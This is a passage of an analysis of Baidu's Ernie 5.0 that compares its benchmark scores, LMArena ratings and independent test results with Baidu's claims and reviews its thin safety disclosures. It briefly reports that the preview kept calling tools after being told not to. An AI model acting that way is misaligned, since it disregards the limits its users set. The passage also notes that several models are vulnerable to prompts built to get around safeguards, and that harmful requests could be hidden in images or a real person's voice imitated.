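| ACEBench, English | correct use of tools | 87.70 | 81.40 | 80.90 | 79.30 | 80.90 |
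| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 86.36 | 82.40 | 86.40 | 85.70 | 91.90 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many fields | 25.81 | 25.10 | 21.60 | 24.80 | 37.50 |
| MMLU-Pro | harder exam questions | 83.80 | 85.00 | 86.20 | 87.10 | 86.88 |
| HMMT 2025 | competition mathematics | 79.58 | 86.67 | 81.20 | 93.30 | 93.33 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | competitive programming | 76.21 | 81.06 | 72.90 | 81.70 | 86.34 |
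| SpreadSheetBench | work with spreadsheets | 40.08 | 35.29 | 27.70 | 34.00 | 55.36 |

Ernie came first on six of the 21 tests, all of them in factual recall, instruction following or tool use. It came last on MMLU-Pro, HMMT and BBEH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks). HMMT has only 30 problems, so Ernie trails Gemini 3 Pro by about four problems, but it trails GPT-5 by just as many.

The team's own scores do not support its claim that Ernie "consistently matches or outperforms" DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on most benchmarks in general reasoning, mathematics and coding. Ten of the 21 tests fall into those areas, and the table below shows how often Ernie scored higher than each rival.

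| Rival | Ernie ahead, all 21 tests | Ernie ahead, the 10 tests the sentence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 13 | 4 |
| GPT-5 (High) | 12 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 1 |

If "matches" includes trailing by less than one point, Ernie matches or beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on seven of the ten tests, DeepSeek on five and GPT-5 on four. The sentence is then true of Gemini 2.5 Pro but false of the other two. A claim about all 21 tests would have been correct for all three models, with Ernie ahead of GPT-5 on 12.

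The team also writes that post-training "further improves" the base model's strong results in factual knowledge, but its tables don't show an improvement. ChineseSimpleQA is the only recall test that appears in both, and the score there fell from 90.09 to 86.03. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model forgot anything, because the solved examples may have helped the base model.

Ernie's base model led DeepSeek's by 7.3 points on MMLU-Pro and 7.0 on LiveCodeBench, but the finished model trails DeepSeek's by 1.2 and 4.9 points. Ernie kept almost all of its lead on GPQA-Diamond. DeepSeek started from a weaker and much smaller base model, but post-training evidently raised its scores on the first two tests more than it raised Ernie's. Baidu's reinforcement learning techniques may have kept training stable, but these scores are not evidence that they improved the model's reasoning more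 than its rivals' methods would have.

Baidu ran these tests with its own software, ERNIE-Eval. The model scored well on instruction following, but shortly after the November preview came out, a developer reported that it kept calling tools after being told not to. Baidu acknowledged the problem and said it was working on a fix, according to *Baidu's Multimodal Bids*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

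### What users preferred on LMArena

LMArena ranks models by popular vote. A user types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the user picks the better answer. From many such votes, the site calculates a rating R for each model. On the usual scale, the chance that model A wins against model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 10 points means that the higher-rated model wins 51.4 percent of the time, and a lead of 40 points means 56 percent. The Decoder reported that on 15 January 2026 Ernie 5.0 had a rating of 1,460, eighth in the world and first among Chinese models. It was about level with GPT-5.1 (High) and ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In mathematics it came second, behind GPT-5.2 (High).

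Small differences in rank mean little. AIGazine, a minor outlet, gave an early preview of Ernie 5.0 a rating of 1,432, plus or minus 13, based on 2,132 votes. That margin is about what chance alone would produce. With n votes, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, which here is 1.1 percentage points, or 7.5 rating points. The usual 95 percent margin is twice that, or about 15 points. The preview was tied for second place at the time. *Baidu’s Multimodal Bids* later placed it behind the leading models, including the Chinese models Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2-Thinking.

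LMArena's voters ranked Ernie ahead of almost every other model in mathematics, but in Baidu's own tests it came last of five on the HMMT competition and fourth on AIME 2025, another competition. Most people probably ask easier questions than those in competitions, and a voter who can't solve a problem may choose the answer with the clearer explanation. That preference is useful for customers to know, but it doesn't measure the hardest mathematics a model can do.

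The ranking is very weak evidence about architecture. Voters see only text, so the ranking doesn't test Ernie's handling of images, audio or video. The rating also reflects everything that went into the model, including its style of answering. The preview of the much smaller Ernie 5.1, for example, later scored 16 points higher, presumably because of its new post-training. At most, the ranking shows that training on four media did not stop Baidu from building a chatbot that people like about as much as GPT-5.1.

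Ernie 5.0 soon lost its place among Chinese models. By March 2026, Fudan University was comparing the leaderboard's leader with a different Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, in an analysis of the state of AI.

### Tests by outsiders

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran its benchmarks on the November preview. Dataconomy's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview* lists the results as of March 2026 but omits the decimal point from three of them. Design for Online's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview* gives two of those three correctly. The comparison below shows the Artificial Analysis results beside Baidu's scores for the finished model.

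| Benchmark | November preview, tested by Artificial Analysis | Finished model, tested by Baidu |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83 | 83.80 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 77.7 | 86.36 |
| AIME 2025 | 85 | 89.06 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.7 | 25.81 |
| LiveCodeBench | 81.2 | 76.21 |
| TAU2 (customer service with tools) | 83.9 | 78.79 |

Baidu's figures are higher on four tests and lower on two, so they do not look uniformly inflated. The testers may have used different tasks from LiveCodeBench and TAU2. The doubling on Humanity's Last Exam most needs explaining. Two more months of training or different ways of asking and grading the questions could have produced it. An independent test of the finished model would settle which explanation is right.

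The preview scored 29.1 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. GPT-5.2 had the highest score at the start of 2026, 51, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. The preview still ranked in the top third of both Dataconomy's and Design for Online's lists, which include many small and old models. It was also wordy, producing 40 million tokens during the tests, compared with a median of 8.3 million for its comparison group.

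The preview did much worse on less familiar tests. It scored 41.4 on IFBench, which checks whether a model can follow unusual instructions. Baidu reports 93.35 for the finished model on IFEval, an older test whose instruction types developers have known for years. The preview scored 25 on Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of command-line tasks.

The preview scored 6.7 percent on reasoning over long documents. The page that reports this score has misprints, so the number may be wrong. If it is right, either the preview was nearly useless for the task or something went wrong in the test. Baidu's benchmarks don't resolve the question, because none of them is designed to test long documents. That omission is strange, since the team trained the model on sequences of 128K tokens and called the extension "lossless".

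Artificial Analysis lists a narrower product than the one Baidu describes. Its *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview* gives text, images and video as inputs and only text as output. According to the company's Japanese-language page, the model has no score on the current version of its index and no public interface for developers. Baidu had offered access through Qianfan at launch, for $0.85 per million input tokens and $3.40 per million output tokens, according to *Baidu’s Multimodal Bids*.

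*OpenCompass* (2026), a paper on a testing platform, averages models' scores on six benchmarks that Baidu also ran. Zhipu's GLM-5 averages 78.98, its predecessor GLM-4.7 averages 77.61, and GLM-4.6 averages 73.32. Baidu's scores for Ernie 5.0 on the same six average 75.8, between the two older GLM models. Ernie had been ahead of GLM-4.7 on LMArena. Its deficit here is small and the testers differ, but the result fits the other evidence that Ernie is better at conversation and facts than at hard problems. Ernie 5.0 is still a big improvement on Baidu's previous generation. The largest Ernie 4.5 text model averages 54.67, though it does not reason at length before it answers.

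By late 2026, Ernie 5.0's scores on hard problems look dated. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, 48 points higher than Ernie 5.0. Claude Fable 5.2 used tools and Ernie 5.0 apparently did not, but tools are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

### What Baidu discloses about safety

The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* has no section on safety evaluation. The ERNIE Team says it filtered unsafe material out of the pre-training data, and it gives a single safety score, in a table on audio. The score comes from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that the VoiceBench suite presents as speech. Ernie 5.0 refused 99.23 percent of them, or all but four.

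The AdvBench score is weak evidence of how safe the model is. All the systems in Baidu's comparison scored between 98.46 and 100, so the test no longer separates them. Even Ernie's base model scored 98.65, before the post-training that normally teaches a model to refuse. Either the pre-training data already contained many refusals, or the scoring counts some merely unhelpful answers as refusals. AdvBench requests are also blunt, whereas people who want to misuse a model usually disguise their intent.

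*ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI in education, shows that a model can refuse most harmful prompts and still be vulnerable to prompts designed to get around its safeguards. The Chinese models it covers refused 94.7 to 99.7 percent of harmful prompts, and the American ones only 39.5 to 50.4 percent. On prompts designed to get around safeguards, however, GPT-5.4 scored 100 percent and Claude 90.2, while several Chinese models scored between 40 and 70. These results are for a group of models, not Ernie 5.0 specifically, but they are a good reason not to read much into the score of 99.23.

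Baidu reports no refusal rate for written requests, no tests of disguised ones, and nothing on whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Because the model also handles images and audio, someone could hide a harmful request in a picture, or use the speaker embedding, which sets the voice of generated speech, to imitate a real person. Baidu describes how the embedding works but not what prevents such use.

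Baidu is not unusual in this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks. Fudan University noted that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40.

No independent safety assessment of Ernie 5.0 appears to be public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on their safety practices but does not include Baidu. Of the three Chinese companies it covers, Zhipu (listed under its international name, Z.ai) and Alibaba Cloud each received a D−, and DeepSeek received an F. The highest grade was Anthropic's C+.
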